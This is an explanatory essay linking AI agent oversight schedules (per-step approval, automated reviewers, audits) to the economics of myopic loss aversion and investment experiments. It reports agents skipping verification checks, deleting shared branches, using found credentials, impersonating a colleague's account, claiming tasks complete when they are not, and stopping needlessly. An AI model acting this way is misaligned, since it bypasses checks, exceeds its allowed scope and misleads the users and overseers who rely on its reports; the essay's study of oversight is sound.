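# Does the frequency of oversight change how cautiously AI agents act?

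## What does it mean to review an AI agent often or rarely?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions with tools. It might run commands, edit files, search the web, send messages or make payments. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to reverse, so the people who deploy agents usually have a person or an automated system review what the agent does. The reviewer can approve, reject, correct or score the agent's actions. The review can happen at every action, after a batch of actions, or only at the end.

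People mostly choose among these schedules based on cost and safety. The schedule might also affect how boldly the agent acts. Humans often take less risk when they evaluate their results more frequently, an effect economists call myopic loss aversion. Testing whether agents do the same first requires defining "more frequently" and "less risk" for an AI agent.

### The loop

Most agents run in a loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains how it works in Codex, the company's coding agent. The program sends the user's request to the model. The model replies either with a final answer or with a request to use a tool, for instance a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the text the model has already received, and queries the model again. This goes on until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message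 to the user. Each action in the loop is a step. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write a whole run as an alternating sequence:

x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂, …, x_T

Here x is the state of the agent and its surroundings, a is the action the model chooses, and o is the result it then observes.

The agent therefore learns the direct result of every action whether or not anybody reviews it. If a test fails, the error message is in the text on the next pass. A reviewer's verdict can reach the agent the same way. One example is Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. When its automated reviewer refuses an action, the refusal comes back as if it were the tool's output, with an instruction to look for a safer path, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A review cannot change what the agent does during that run if it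 leaves no trace in the agent's text and the agent has no other reason to expect it.

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug and release the new version of a program. The check that runs before each release fails, perhaps for a trivial reason. The agent can investigate, which is slow, or retry the release with the check switched off. The shortcut usually saves time but occasionally breaks something that other people depend on. Anthropic describes a real case like this, adapted from its incident log, in which an agent retried a failed release with a flag that skipped verification. In another, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel copies of the code), and it tried to delete the ones on the shared server.

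### Where a review can enter

An approval gate before each step pauses the loop after the model requests a tool and before the tool runs. If the agent proposes to skip the check, nothing happens until somebody agrees. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how developers build these systems, lists two common alternatives. The agent can act and then show its results before it continues, or it can run freely and wait for a person only when a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation.

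A reviewer can also approve a plan, or look at several steps together. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow with a review before the agent executes a plan and another before it reports back, if the session has passed ten tool calls or five minutes of execution. The agent records the findings, so this is partly self-review. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one command. For example, a reviewer could approve "Fix the bug, then release" without knowing that the agent would skip a check.

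Programmers can already check an agent's work at the end of a run through the pull request, a bundle of proposed changes that waits for someone to accept it into the shared code. But *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a fintech startup, cites research in which most AI-generated pull requests received no human review. A pull request also contains only the code, and the commands that the agent ran along the way may have had effects that don't appear there. For this reason, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who review only outputs will miss errors, and that oversight has to happen during the run.

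In the lightest form of review, people check only a sample of an agent's outputs afterwards. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with agents in use. Some of these teams have a model score its confidence in each output, and people then check the low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the rest.

Developers combine several kinds of oversight. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company. They found that developers set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, watched it live and reviewed its work afterwards.

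### What "frequency" bundles together

Switching from one of these arrangements to another changes several things at once, so a study that varies "frequency" is hard to interpret unless readers know which of those things changed.

*Feedback frequency* is how often the decision-maker learns the results. An agent gets two kinds of feedback. It sees tool results at every step, but it sees verdicts only when a reviewer gives them. *Decision frequency* is how often the agent can make a new choice. In an ordinary loop it chooses at every step, but if it must follow an approved plan exactly, it makes only one decision, even if the plan has twenty steps.

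The *evaluation period* is the series of outcomes that someone adds up before judging the total a gain or a loss. Suppose the agent skips the check on ten releases, saves time on nine and breaks the tenth. A reviewer who judges each release separately sees nine small gains and one loss, while a reviewer who judges all ten together sees a single total, which may be good or bad depending on how much damage the failure did.

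Review frequency can also mean the probability that a reviewer checks a given step. Reviewing every tenth step takes the same effort as reviewing a random tenth of the steps, but the agent could predict the reviews only in the first case.

Finally, reviews differ in timing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, distinguishes them by whether someone can intervene before an output takes effect, however much time has passed. A batch of decisions that waits overnight for approval therefore still counts as reviewed beforehand. A reviewer who sees an action before it happens has only a proposal to assess, while one who sees it afterwards may have an actual gain or loss to judge.

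For a task of twenty steps, some typical schedules compare like this:

| Schedule | When the agent learns the verdict | Steps judged together | Chance that a given step gets a check | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | At every step | 1 | 100% | Before the action |
| Approval of the plan | At the start | 20 | 100% as planned, 0% as carried out | Before any action |
| Review of every five steps | After steps 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 5 | 100% | After the action |
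| Check at the end | After the last step | 20 | Up to 100%, less if the reviewer sees only the result | After most effects |
| Later audit of one run in ten | Not during the run | 20 | 10% | After all effects |

Counting steps is also a poor way to measure how often an agent is reviewed. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and those two caused the damage. Two agents reviewed once every ten steps could therefore take very different numbers of consequential actions between reviews.

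### Caution, and what resembles it

Caution is a tendency to choose safer actions, and boldness is a tendency to choose riskier ones, regardless of which are better on average. We can't observe these tendencies directly, but some behaviour leaves a record.

An agent may ask for permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted the common reasons Claude Code stops on its own. It stopped to get approval or confirmation before an action in 11% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to offer a choice between approaches in 35%. Only the stops for approval are a fairly clear sign of caution. An agent can offer a choice just because the user's taste matters.

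A cautious agent may choose an action it can undo, such as moving a file instead of deleting it. Everyday work offers few chances to observe this choice. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions in a sample of nearly a million looked irreversible, so an experimenter probably has to construct risky choices instead of waiting for them.

A cautious agent may also do less than the user asked, or stop early, but the evidence on this is unclear. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 51% had intervened because an agent changed more than they requested, which looks like boldness. But 41% often met agents that reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken. Those agents did less than asked, but caution seems a poor explanation because they claimed to have finished.

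A measure of caution has to exclude mistakes that come from incompetence. Anthropic distinguishes "overeager" acts, where the agent uses a credential it found or deletes something that was in its way, from honest mistakes, where it wrongly believes a shared resource is its own. An agent that makes fewer honest mistakes under close review has become better informed or reads more carefully, but it is not necessarily less willing to take risks.

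A similar problem arises when the agent is following explicit instructions. If it was told to ask before every command, we can't tell from its questions whether it would have asked otherwise. Likewise, if the user spelled out a destructive command, we can't tell from the agent's running it whether it would have chosen to do so itself.

Caution is also different from good judgement, because a cautious act can be the wrong one. If the release check fails for trivial reasons almost every time and a bad release takes a minute to undo, an agent that always investigates wastes its user's time. But if people's safety depends on what the program controls, skipping the check is reckless even when no harm results. Wang and colleagues note that stopping can preserve safety but keep the agent from completing its task, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary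 questions.

One run that Wang and colleagues examine shows how badly a single score could mislead. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Judged by how it spent most of its turns, the agent was extremely passive, but its one important choice, renaming the account, was bold and nothing in the task called for it.

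### How people review agents now

Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and concentrated on 86 systems in production or in a pilot. They asked how many steps the system could execute before it required a user's input. Of the 60 who answered, 47% chose "four or fewer" and another 21% "ten or fewer", so 68% reported a limit of at most ten steps. (The body of the paper gives this as "fewer than 10", but the answer option included ten.) Longer runs were more common when the researchers added prototypes and research systems. In interviews, teams said that they limit steps because of the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the agent's planning, and delay.

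The figure is a limited measure of review. A user can answer a clarifying question without reviewing anything, and the survey question does not cover how many of the ten steps anyone looks at. Respondents also came largely through the researchers' networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating the numbers as fixed prevalence estimates.

Coding agents have since come to work for longer without a person involved. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

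Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August an automated reviewer would by default replace step-by-step human approval in new sessions on several of its subscription plans. The company's case rests partly on approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention as requests pile up. Users approved 97% of requests for single actions, though they rejected 39% of plans. If the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

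OpenAI has a comparable system for Codex, where most actions run inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and only those that cross its boundary need approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. The automated reviewer examined 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer route in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The user is now consulted very rarely, but the agent is reviewed as often as it would be under manual approval. Any claim about "less frequent oversight" therefore has to specify whether it means how often the user is consulted or how often the agent is reviewed.

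In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers required approval or a warning before risky actions and 56% inspected the code changes. Only 20% logged or audited what the agent had done.

### The question

These figures can't show whether the review schedule changes the agent's behaviour, because people fit the schedule to the work. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and in 67% on highly complex ones. A comparison of closely and loosely reviewed agents would therefore largely compare easy tasks with hard ones, and novice users with experienced ones. In Claude Code, the agent's behaviour can also change the schedule, since manual approval returns if the agent keeps proposing risky actions.

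An agent's caution has to be measured by how often it picks the riskier action when a safer one is also available, as a share of all such choices and before any reviewer rules on them. This measure would include the seven denied actions in the OpenAI snapshot. Damage is a poor measure because an effective approval gate reduces the number of risky actions that go ahead, even if the agent proposes as many as ever.

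Does changing only the review schedule change the share of risky actions an agent chooses, if the task, the agent and the stakes stay the same? The agent stays the same if it has the same model, tools and instructions, apart from whatever tells it about the schedule. The stakes stay the same if the chance of breaking something and the resulting harm are the same, and if the same record of work earns the same total reward or penalty, so that ten reviews do not bring ten times the punishment of one.

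## Why might frequent evaluation make someone more cautious, or bolder?

If the agent, the task and the stakes stay the same, it isn't obvious why the review schedule should matter, because ten outcomes add up to the same total whether somebody looks at them one at a time or all together. Economists have an explanation, which began with a bet over lunch, for why people might still choose differently.

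### Samuelson's bet

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson recalled offering some colleagues a bet on a coin toss. They would win $200 if they called it correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One colleague refused a single toss because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but offered to play if Samuelson promised a hundred tosses.

Benartzi and Thaler (1993), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, turned the colleague's reason into a formula. A gain of x dollars is worth x, and a loss of x dollars is worth −2.5x. Giving a loss more weight than an equal gain in this way is *loss aversion*, and Benartzi and Thaler put typical estimates of the weight at around 2. With a weight of 2.5, one toss is worth

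½ × 200 − ½ × 2.5 × 100 = −25

so the colleague refuses. Two tosses have a 25% chance of winning $400 in total, a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200. If he judges only the total, the pair is worth

¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 2.5 × 200 = +25

and he accepts. But if he judges the two tosses separately, each is still worth −25. The bet and his dislike of losing are the same in both cases, and only the evaluation period has changed.

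The difference comes entirely from when he wins one toss and loses the other. Someone who judges each toss separately values this outcome at 200 − 250 = −50, while someone who judges the total values it at 100, because the total is a gain and the extra weight applies only to losses.

*Narrow bracketing* means judging each choice alone instead of together with the others it will be added to. Benartzi and Thaler call the combination of loss aversion and frequent evaluation *myopic loss aversion*.

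Evaluation frequency doesn't affect someone who maximises the average outcome. One toss earns $50 on average and two earn $100, so this person accepts both bets. Grouping the outcomes differently doesn't change this, because the average of a total is always the sum of the averages.

A very loss-averse person may not be affected either. With this formula, a person accepts one toss if the loss weight is below 2, two tosses judged together if it is below 3, and three if it is below 5. Judging two tosses together instead of one at a time therefore changes the decision only for weights between 2 and 3. The real colleague told Samuelson that he would also refuse two tosses, which suggests a weight above 3 if the formula describes him at all.

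### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson thought his colleague had made a mistake. Suppose you would refuse a single toss no matter how much you had won or lost on earlier ones. After 99 tosses you would then refuse the hundredth, so a hundred tosses must be worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none, which means you should also refuse the series of a hundred.

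The argument holds only if you would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the sequence could lead to. A hundred tosses could leave you anywhere from $10,000 poorer to $20,000 richer than you are now. Samuelson warned against applying the theorem where this condition fails, because someone who would accept single tosses when richer might reasonably accept a long sequence now.

Samuelson also thought that his colleague was wrong to focus on the chance of coming out ahead. That chance is over 99% after a hundred tosses, but the largest possible loss grows from $100 to $10,000. He advised dividing the risk instead of adding to it, by asking for a hundred tosses that each win $2 or lose $1.

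Does the argument work against a loss-averse person? It depends on when that person starts counting again from zero. Suppose the colleague agrees to two tosses and measures everything from where he stood before the first:

- If he wins the first, he is at +200. Another toss takes him to +400 or +100, which is worth 250, so he wants to continue.
- If he loses the first, he is at −100, which feels like −250. Another toss takes him to +100 or −200, which is worth −200, so he wants to continue here too.

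He never wants to refuse the last toss, so Samuelson's backward reasoning can't begin. But if he starts counting gains and losses from zero again after the first toss, the second is worth −25 to him whatever the first result, so he refuses again. This is why Benartzi and Thaler say he would accept two bets only if he did not have to watch them play out.

Samuelson's advice about smaller stakes wouldn't help this person. A toss for $2 against $1 is worth −0.25, so the smaller bet is less unattractive but still not worth taking. In a footnote, Samuelson had considered a similar person, whose valuation of money has a sharp corner at exactly his present wealth. He dismissed the case as a quibble, since giving the man a dollar would move him off the corner. Under loss aversion, the corner moves with him, because he measures gains and losses from his current wealth.

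### The high returns on shares

Benartzi and Thaler used this idea to address a well-known puzzle in finance about why anyone would hold short-term US government debt when shares had returned so much more. Since 1926, shares had returned about 7% a year after inflation, while the debt had returned less than 1%. The economists Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott had calculated in 1985 that ordinary risk aversion could explain the gap only if it were implausibly strong. Someone that averse to risk would be indifferent between a sure $51,209 and an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000.

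Ordinary risk aversion also gives no general reason for the time horizon to matter. Benartzi and Thaler cite earlier proofs that, if returns are unpredictable, investors with a wide range of preferences should hold the same proportion of shares at age 35 as at 64. Under loss aversion, the time between evaluations does matter, because shares fall almost as often as they rise from day to day, but their gains usually far outweigh their losses over twenty years.

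The important period is the time between evaluations, which may be much shorter than the time until the investor needs the money. Benartzi and Thaler give the example of a young investor who is saving for retirement in 30 years but feels a gain or loss every quarter when they open a letter from the fund.

They then asked how often a loss-averse investor would have to evaluate a portfolio to find shares and bonds equally attractive. They drew 10,000 samples of returns from records from 1926 to 1990, for periods of one to 18 months, and valued each with a standard formula for loss-averse choice. Shares and bonds were equally attractive when the investor evaluated about once a year. They found this plausible, since people file taxes and receive their fullest reports annually. An investor who evaluated once a year would also hold about half shares and half bonds, close to what many people held.

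Less frequent evaluation would make shares more attractive, so investors would demand a smaller extra return for holding them:

| Evaluation period | Extra return on shares needed to match bonds |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.5% a year |
| 2 years | 4.65% |
| 5 years | 3.0% |
| 10 years | 2.0% |
| 20 years | 1.4% |

These figures show that myopic loss aversion could have produced the historical returns, but not that it did. Benartzi and Thaler say that nobody can prove an explanation of this kind correct, and economists still disagree about the puzzle. Different combinations of loss aversion and evaluation frequency can also fit the same returns, so we can't determine from the returns alone which combination is right. With a simplified formula, a loss weight of 2.25 implies evaluation every eight months, and a weight of 2.77 implies evaluation every twelve.

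### A gamble that works the other way

The usual finding is that frequent evaluation makes people more cautious. In *The impact of feedback frequency on risk taking* (2000), Langer and Weber argued that this does not hold when the gamble's risk profile changes. In *Myopic prospect theory vs. myopic loss aversion* (2003), they argued that for some gambles, frequent evaluation should make people bolder.

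One of their gambles has a 90% chance of winning 15 and a 10% chance of losing 100. It resembles a loan to a shaky company, which usually pays a modest return and occasionally defaults. On average it gains 3.5. Three plays have these possible totals:

| Losses in three plays | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +45 | 72.9% |
| 1 | −70 | 24.3% |
| 2 | −185 | 2.7% |
| 3 | −300 | 0.1% |

The chance of ending behind rises from 10% after one play to 27.1% after three, whereas with Samuelson's bet it falls from 50% after one toss to 25% after two.

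To value this gamble we need one more feature of how people treat money, which is that each additional dollar matters a little less than the one before. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, represents this by raising amounts to the power 0.88. A gain of x is worth x^0.88, and a loss of x is worth −λ times x^0.88, where λ is the loss weight. Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, use 1.6 instead, to match other estimates. With λ = 1.6 and probabilities taken at face value:

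One play: 0.9 × 15^0.88 − 0.1 × 1.6 × 100^0.88 ≈ +0.55

Three plays judged together: 0.729 × 45^0.88 − 1.6 × (0.243 × 70^0.88 + 0.027 × 185^0.88 + 0.001 × 300^0.88) ≈ −0.08

This person accepts the gamble when judging each play alone and refuses it when judging three together.

The reversal comes from the most common case, three wins. Judged separately, three gains of 15 are worth about 10.8 each, or 32.5 in all, but judged as a single gain of 45, they are worth only 28.5. The higher chance of ending behind doesn't explain the reversal. In the cases that include a loss, judging the total makes the results look slightly better, since the wins offset part of the loss.

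Experimental evidence also counts against the simple explanation. Zeisberger, Langer and Weber (2012), in *Why does myopia decrease the willingness to invest?*, ran an experiment designed to separate dislike of the mere chance of a loss from loss aversion. The chance of a loss mattered less than findings from other settings had suggested, and the results supported loss aversion.

The reversal also couldn't happen with the simpler formula we used for Samuelson's bet. If every dollar of gain counts the same, and every dollar of loss counts for a fixed amount more than that, grouping outcomes can only help, because each dollar of gain that cancels a dollar of loss removes more pain than pleasure. Loss aversion alone can therefore make frequent evaluation a reason for caution, but a reason for boldness also requires that each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before.

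In this example, the reversal between one play and three occurs only for a narrow range of loss weights, from about 1.59 to 1.70. At a weight of 2.25, the person refuses both, with values of about −3.2 and −8.6. Even at 1.6, which is in that range, the person would accept four plays judged together. If the person also overweights small probabilities, as prospect theory's full formula assumes, the 10% chance of loss counts as about 17%, and both one play and three look bad.

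The arithmetic is fragile, so the experiment matters more. *Myopic risk-seeking* (Haisley, Mostafa and Loewenstein, 2008) reports that people in Langer and Weber's experiment found this gamble more attractive when they evaluated plays one at a time than when they evaluated three together. This supports the predicted direction but doesn't establish that the people used anything like this formula.

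Schwaiger and Hueber (2021), in *Do MTurkers Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, also varied the gamble, with 937 online workers. They found no significant effect of frequency with either of their two gambles. The chance of losing was 67% in one and 50% in the other, so they didn't test what happens when losses are rare and large. They calculated that Langer and Weber's theory wouldn't predict a reversal for the 50% gamble, however heavily people weigh losses.

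### Lottery tickets

Haisley and colleagues found another case where judging choices one at a time makes people bolder. They approached 122 people at a bus station in Pittsburgh and paid them $5 each to complete an unrelated survey. Participants could keep the money or spend some of it on $1 lottery tickets, which return 53 cents on average.

One group received the $5 a dollar at a time, decided each time whether to buy a ticket, and bought 1.58 tickets on average. A second group received all $5 at once and decided how many tickets to buy, from none to five. They bought 0.75 on average. A third group could buy only five tickets or none, and averaged 0.64. After controlling for age, education and other characteristics, Haisley and colleagues estimated that people in the second group bought 44% as many tickets as those in the first.

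Nobody could scratch a ticket until the end, so the difference can't come from learning the results more often. It might come partly from how the experimenters handed over the money, since a dollar received on its own may feel more like spare change than a dollar received as part of a $5 payment.

A second experiment with 117 people added a group who scratched each ticket before deciding whether to buy the next. They bought an average of 1.79 tickets, compared with 1.45 for people who decided one at a time without seeing results and 0.71 for people who decided all at once. The difference between the two one-at-a-time groups was too small to distinguish from chance. Seeing the results didn't discourage people from buying, and those who had just bought a losing ticket were more likely to buy another than those who had just bought a winning one.

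Haisley and colleagues explain this without loss aversion. They suggest that people treat a cost of $1 as negligible but notice a cost of $5. People also overvalue the step from no chance of winning to a tiny chance, while a second ticket only slightly increases that chance. A coding agent might similarly keep retrying an unlikely fix because each attempt takes only a minute.

Haisley and colleagues propose that judging choices together generally brings people closer to maximising their average payoff. That fits both Samuelson's bet, which is worth taking on average, and lottery tickets, which aren't. But judging plays together made people less willing to take Langer and Weber's gamble, even though it also gains on average. Haisley and colleagues accept that such exceptions exist.

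### The coding agent

The coding agent can either investigate a failed release check or skip it. If we read Langer and Weber's amounts as minutes, skipping saves 15 minutes nine times out of ten and loses 100 minutes one time in ten. Investigating, the careful option, counts as zero because the agent measures the shortcut against it.

A real failure might be rarer and worse than this. Suppose instead that skipping the check saves 15 minutes 99% of the time but loses 1,000 minutes the other 1%. Suppose also that the same agent can sometimes try an unproven method, which is equally likely to save 150 minutes or lose 100. All three actions save time on average.

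The next table shows the loss weight below which the agent takes each action, with the same power of 0.88 and unweighted probabilities. The higher the number, the more loss-averse an agent can be and still take the action.

| Action | Judged alone | Three judged together | Ten judged together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try the unproven method (50% +150, 50% −100) | 1.43 | 2.18 | 4.96 |
| Skip the check (90% +15, 10% −100) | 1.70 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
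| Skip the check, rarer and worse failure (99% +15, 1% −1,000) | 2.46 | 2.17 | 1.94 |

An agent with a loss weight of 2.25, Tversky and Kahneman's estimate, avoids the unproven method when it judges each action alone, but it skips the check if failure is rare and severe. When it judges ten actions at a time, it tries the method and does the check. Judging less often therefore makes the agent bolder about one kind of action and more cautious about the other. An experiment that offered both kinds but reported only the total number of risky actions might find no effect, because the two changes could cancel out.

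Many of the shortcuts that worry people who deploy agents have the second shape. Overwriting a file without keeping a copy, using a credential that happens to be available, or deleting something that seems unused usually saves a little time but occasionally causes serious damage. Reviewing every step could make a loss-averse agent more willing to take such shortcuts, though a reviewer would probably expect the opposite.

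This is a possibility, not a general prediction. In the middle row of the table, the agent is *more* willing to skip the check when ten releases are judged together than when each is judged alone. Even with the rarer failure, skipping the check becomes attractive again once the batch is large enough, because it saves time on average. At a loss weight of 2.25, the agent would skip the check on a hundred releases judged together.

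For per-step review to make the agent bolder in this way, several things would have to be true:

1. **The agent gives losses extra weight.** If it maximises the average number of minutes saved, it skips the check under every schedule. Whether language models are loss-averse is an empirical question.

2. **Larger amounts matter less and less to it.** Without this, loss aversion can make per-step evaluation only a source of caution.

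3. **It doesn't greatly exaggerate rare failures.** Prospect theory's full formula treats a 1% chance of loss as about 4%. The agent with a loss weight of 2.25 would then refuse to skip the check even once. An agent that doesn't realise the release could fail has a different problem, and may skip the check under any schedule.

4. **It measures from the careful option.** Suppose the agent takes the user's deadline as zero instead, and investigating would make it 15 minutes late. It now has to choose between a certain loss of 15 minutes and a 10% chance of losing 115. With the same formula it would skip the check whatever its loss weight, and would do so whether it judged one release or three together.

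5. **The damage appears before the count restarts.** If a broken release comes to light only a week later, someone judging each release on the day sees nothing but saved time. At an approval gate, there is no damage to see yet.

6. **The review schedule determines what the agent adds up.** This may be the hardest condition to meet. Since the agent sees its tool results at every step anyway, it might start a new count after each one even if the reviewer looks only at the end. Or it might judge the whole task together even if the reviewer approves every step. In either case, changing the schedule would leave its choices as they were.

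The prediction that per-step review makes an agent more cautious about the unproven method also depends on most of these conditions, though not the second. People can at least report whether they think of their choices one at a time, and experimenters can control when participants see results. Economists have used that control to test the more familiar prediction in investment experiments.

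## Do people take less risk when they are evaluated more often?

In the economists' experiments, people bet or invest real money, and the experimenter controls how often they see their results and how often they can change their choices. No one reviews their decisions. In most of these experiments, people take less risk when they can do both more often. Economists still disagree about the size and cause of the effect, and about which of the two frequencies produces it.

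### The nine-round bet

Most researchers have copied a design from Gneezy and Potters (1997), in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*. Just over 80 students bet in nine rounds, and each round worked like this:

1. The student received a fresh sum of money and chose how much of it to stake, from nothing to all of it.
2. With a probability of one third, the student won 2.5 times the stake. Otherwise the student lost the stake.
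3. The student kept whatever was left, but couldn't bet it in later rounds.

One group chose a stake before each round and saw the result after it. The other group chose a stake only before rounds one, four and seven, had to bet that amount in each of the next three rounds, and saw the three results together. Everyone knew the odds. The first group staked about 50% of their money on average, and the second about 67%.

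A stake of 100 gains about 17 on average, but it loses two times out of three. Three rounds look better:

| Wins in three rounds | Total from staking 100 each time | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −300 | 29.6% |
| 1 | +50 | 44.4% |
| 2 | +400 | 22.2% |
| 3 | +750 | 3.7% |

A single win is larger than two losses combined, so the chance of ending behind falls from 67% after one round to 30% after three. Under the simple formula we used for Samuelson's bet, a person accepts one round if they weigh losses less than 1.25 times as heavily as gains, and accepts three rounds judged together if the weight is below about 1.56. Someone with a weight of 2 would refuse both. Prospect theory's full formula predicts more willingness to bet, because it also overweights the small chance of a big win. Schwaiger and colleagues calculate that, under the full formula, someone with a weight of 1.6 would refuse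 one round and accept three.

### Funds, traders and markets

In another test published the same year, *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997), Thaler, Tversky and colleagues asked 80 students to divide money between two funds over 200 periods, which represented 25 years. One fund behaved like bonds and the other like shares, but the students had to learn this from the results. One group chose before every period, a second chose once per simulated year, and a third chose once every five simulated years. By the end, the first group held a little over 40% in the share fund, while the other two each held roughly two thirds.

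A fourth group chose before every period, but the experimenters had raised the returns of both funds enough to eliminate losses. This group took more risk than the first, as loss aversion predicts.

Professional traders reacted more strongly than students to how often they were evaluated in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (Haigh and List, 2005), which tested the nine-round bet on 54 traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students. The traders staked about 45% when they chose their bets and saw results every round, and about 75% when they did so every three rounds. The students staked about 51% and 62%.

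In *Evaluation Periods and Asset Prices in a Market Experiment*, Gneezy, Kapteyn and Potters (2002) let participants trade a risky asset with one another. Participants still took less risk when they had more information and more freedom to change their portfolios. The asset also sold for less, even though a few bold traders might have bid its price up to what it was worth on average. The paper also describes how Bank Hapoalim, Israel's largest mutual fund manager, switched from monthly to quarterly reports so that occasional drops in prices wouldn't scare investors.

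Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, ran the test outside the laboratory. They invited currency traders to try a new trading platform for two weeks without telling them it was an experiment. Each trader started with a notional £1 million and could move it in and out of a fund that followed the US dollar but rose slightly more than it fell. The traders kept a small share of their profits, about £1,010 on average, as credit on a related platform.

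Half the traders saw the price change every second, while the other half saw it change every four hours. Both groups could trade whenever they liked. Over the last fifth of the experiment, traders with infrequent price updates held 36.4% of their money in the fund, compared with 27.4% for those with frequent updates. Traders with infrequent updates also made 53% more profit. Years of experience made no detectable difference to the effect.

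The gap appeared only towards the end, after traders had time to learn that the fund tended to rise. The same thing happened in the experiment by Thaler and colleagues.

I would be cautious about the size of the effect, though.

Of the 342 people who registered, Larson and colleagues analysed only the 151 professionals who logged in and made at least one trade. If the frequency of prices affected who traded, the two groups may have differed in other ways. The fund also returned 236% on average, compared with about 17% expected from past prices, so holding more of it was unusually profitable. And a trader who sees a new price every second has more reasons to sell and buy back later, which would reduce the average amount they held in the fund even if they didn't mind losses.

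### Does the effect survive realistic returns?

The nine-round bet is unlike ordinary investments because you either more than triple your stake or lose all of it. In *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk Taking?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2017) tested whether the effect depends on this difference. In their main study, participants divided money among four real investment funds for a year, making decisions either weekly or every six months. The researchers paid participants more than $200,000 in total, far more than in comparable experiments. They found no effect on how much risk participants took.

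They then went back to a bet closer to the nine-round one, but with a gain of 25% or a loss of 10%, and with winnings that carried over from round to round. They again found no effect, and concluded that the all-or-nothing gamble had probably caused the earlier results.

However, the second study changed two things at once. When winnings carry over, people may think more about the final total, which should weaken the effect, or they may become more careful because each loss shrinks what they can invest later. Most experiments in this literature were also too small to detect a modest effect reliably, so a null result might only mean that the effect was smaller than before.

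Schwaiger and colleagues designed their preregistered stress test to deal with both problems. They recruited 2,245 students from universities in the Netherlands and Austria, and analysed 2,131 after dropping the fastest and slowest 2.5%. Each student took part in one of six versions of the experiment, and either chose and saw results every round or did so every three rounds. In every version, the students who did so every three rounds invested more:

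| Possible returns | Do winnings carry over? | Rounds | Effect in standard deviations | Extra share invested, after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +250% or −100% | No | 9 | 0.45 | 11.6 points |
| +230% or −90% | No | 9 | 0.36 | 10.2 points |
| +25% or −10% | No | 9 | 0.27 | 7.0 points |
| +25% or −10% | Yes | 9 | 0.28 | 7.8 points |
| +25% or −10% | No | 30 | 0.29 | 5.9 points |
| +25% or −10% | Yes | 30 | 0.42 | 11.8 points |

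The experiment in the fourth row uses the same returns as the second study by Beshears and colleagues, and winnings carry over in both, so its result contradicts theirs fairly directly. The result also doesn't depend much on how the data are analysed. Schwaiger and colleagues tried 13,824 combinations of statistical model, control variables and exclusion rules, and the effect was significant in 99.8% of them. John Beshears accepted the published version as an editor of the journal.

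These effects are small compared with the differences between people. If investments follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, an effect of 0.27 standard deviations means a random person from the infrequent group invests more than a random person from the frequent group about 58% of the time. With an effect of 0.45, this rises to about 62%.

The stress test also doesn't establish how much realistic returns weaken the effect. The smaller effects in the middle rows might be due to chance, since none differs significantly from the effect in the first row. But Schwaiger and colleagues could rule out only differences larger than about 0.25 standard deviations, and a drop of that size would remove more than half of the original effect.

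They also did not repeat the year-long study, in which participants waited a week or more between decisions and chose among four named funds. Schwaiger and colleagues suggest that these features, or interactions between the changes Beshears and colleagues tested together, may explain why that study found no effect. The waiting may matter less for AI agents, because the steps of a run usually follow one another quickly, as rounds do in the laboratory.

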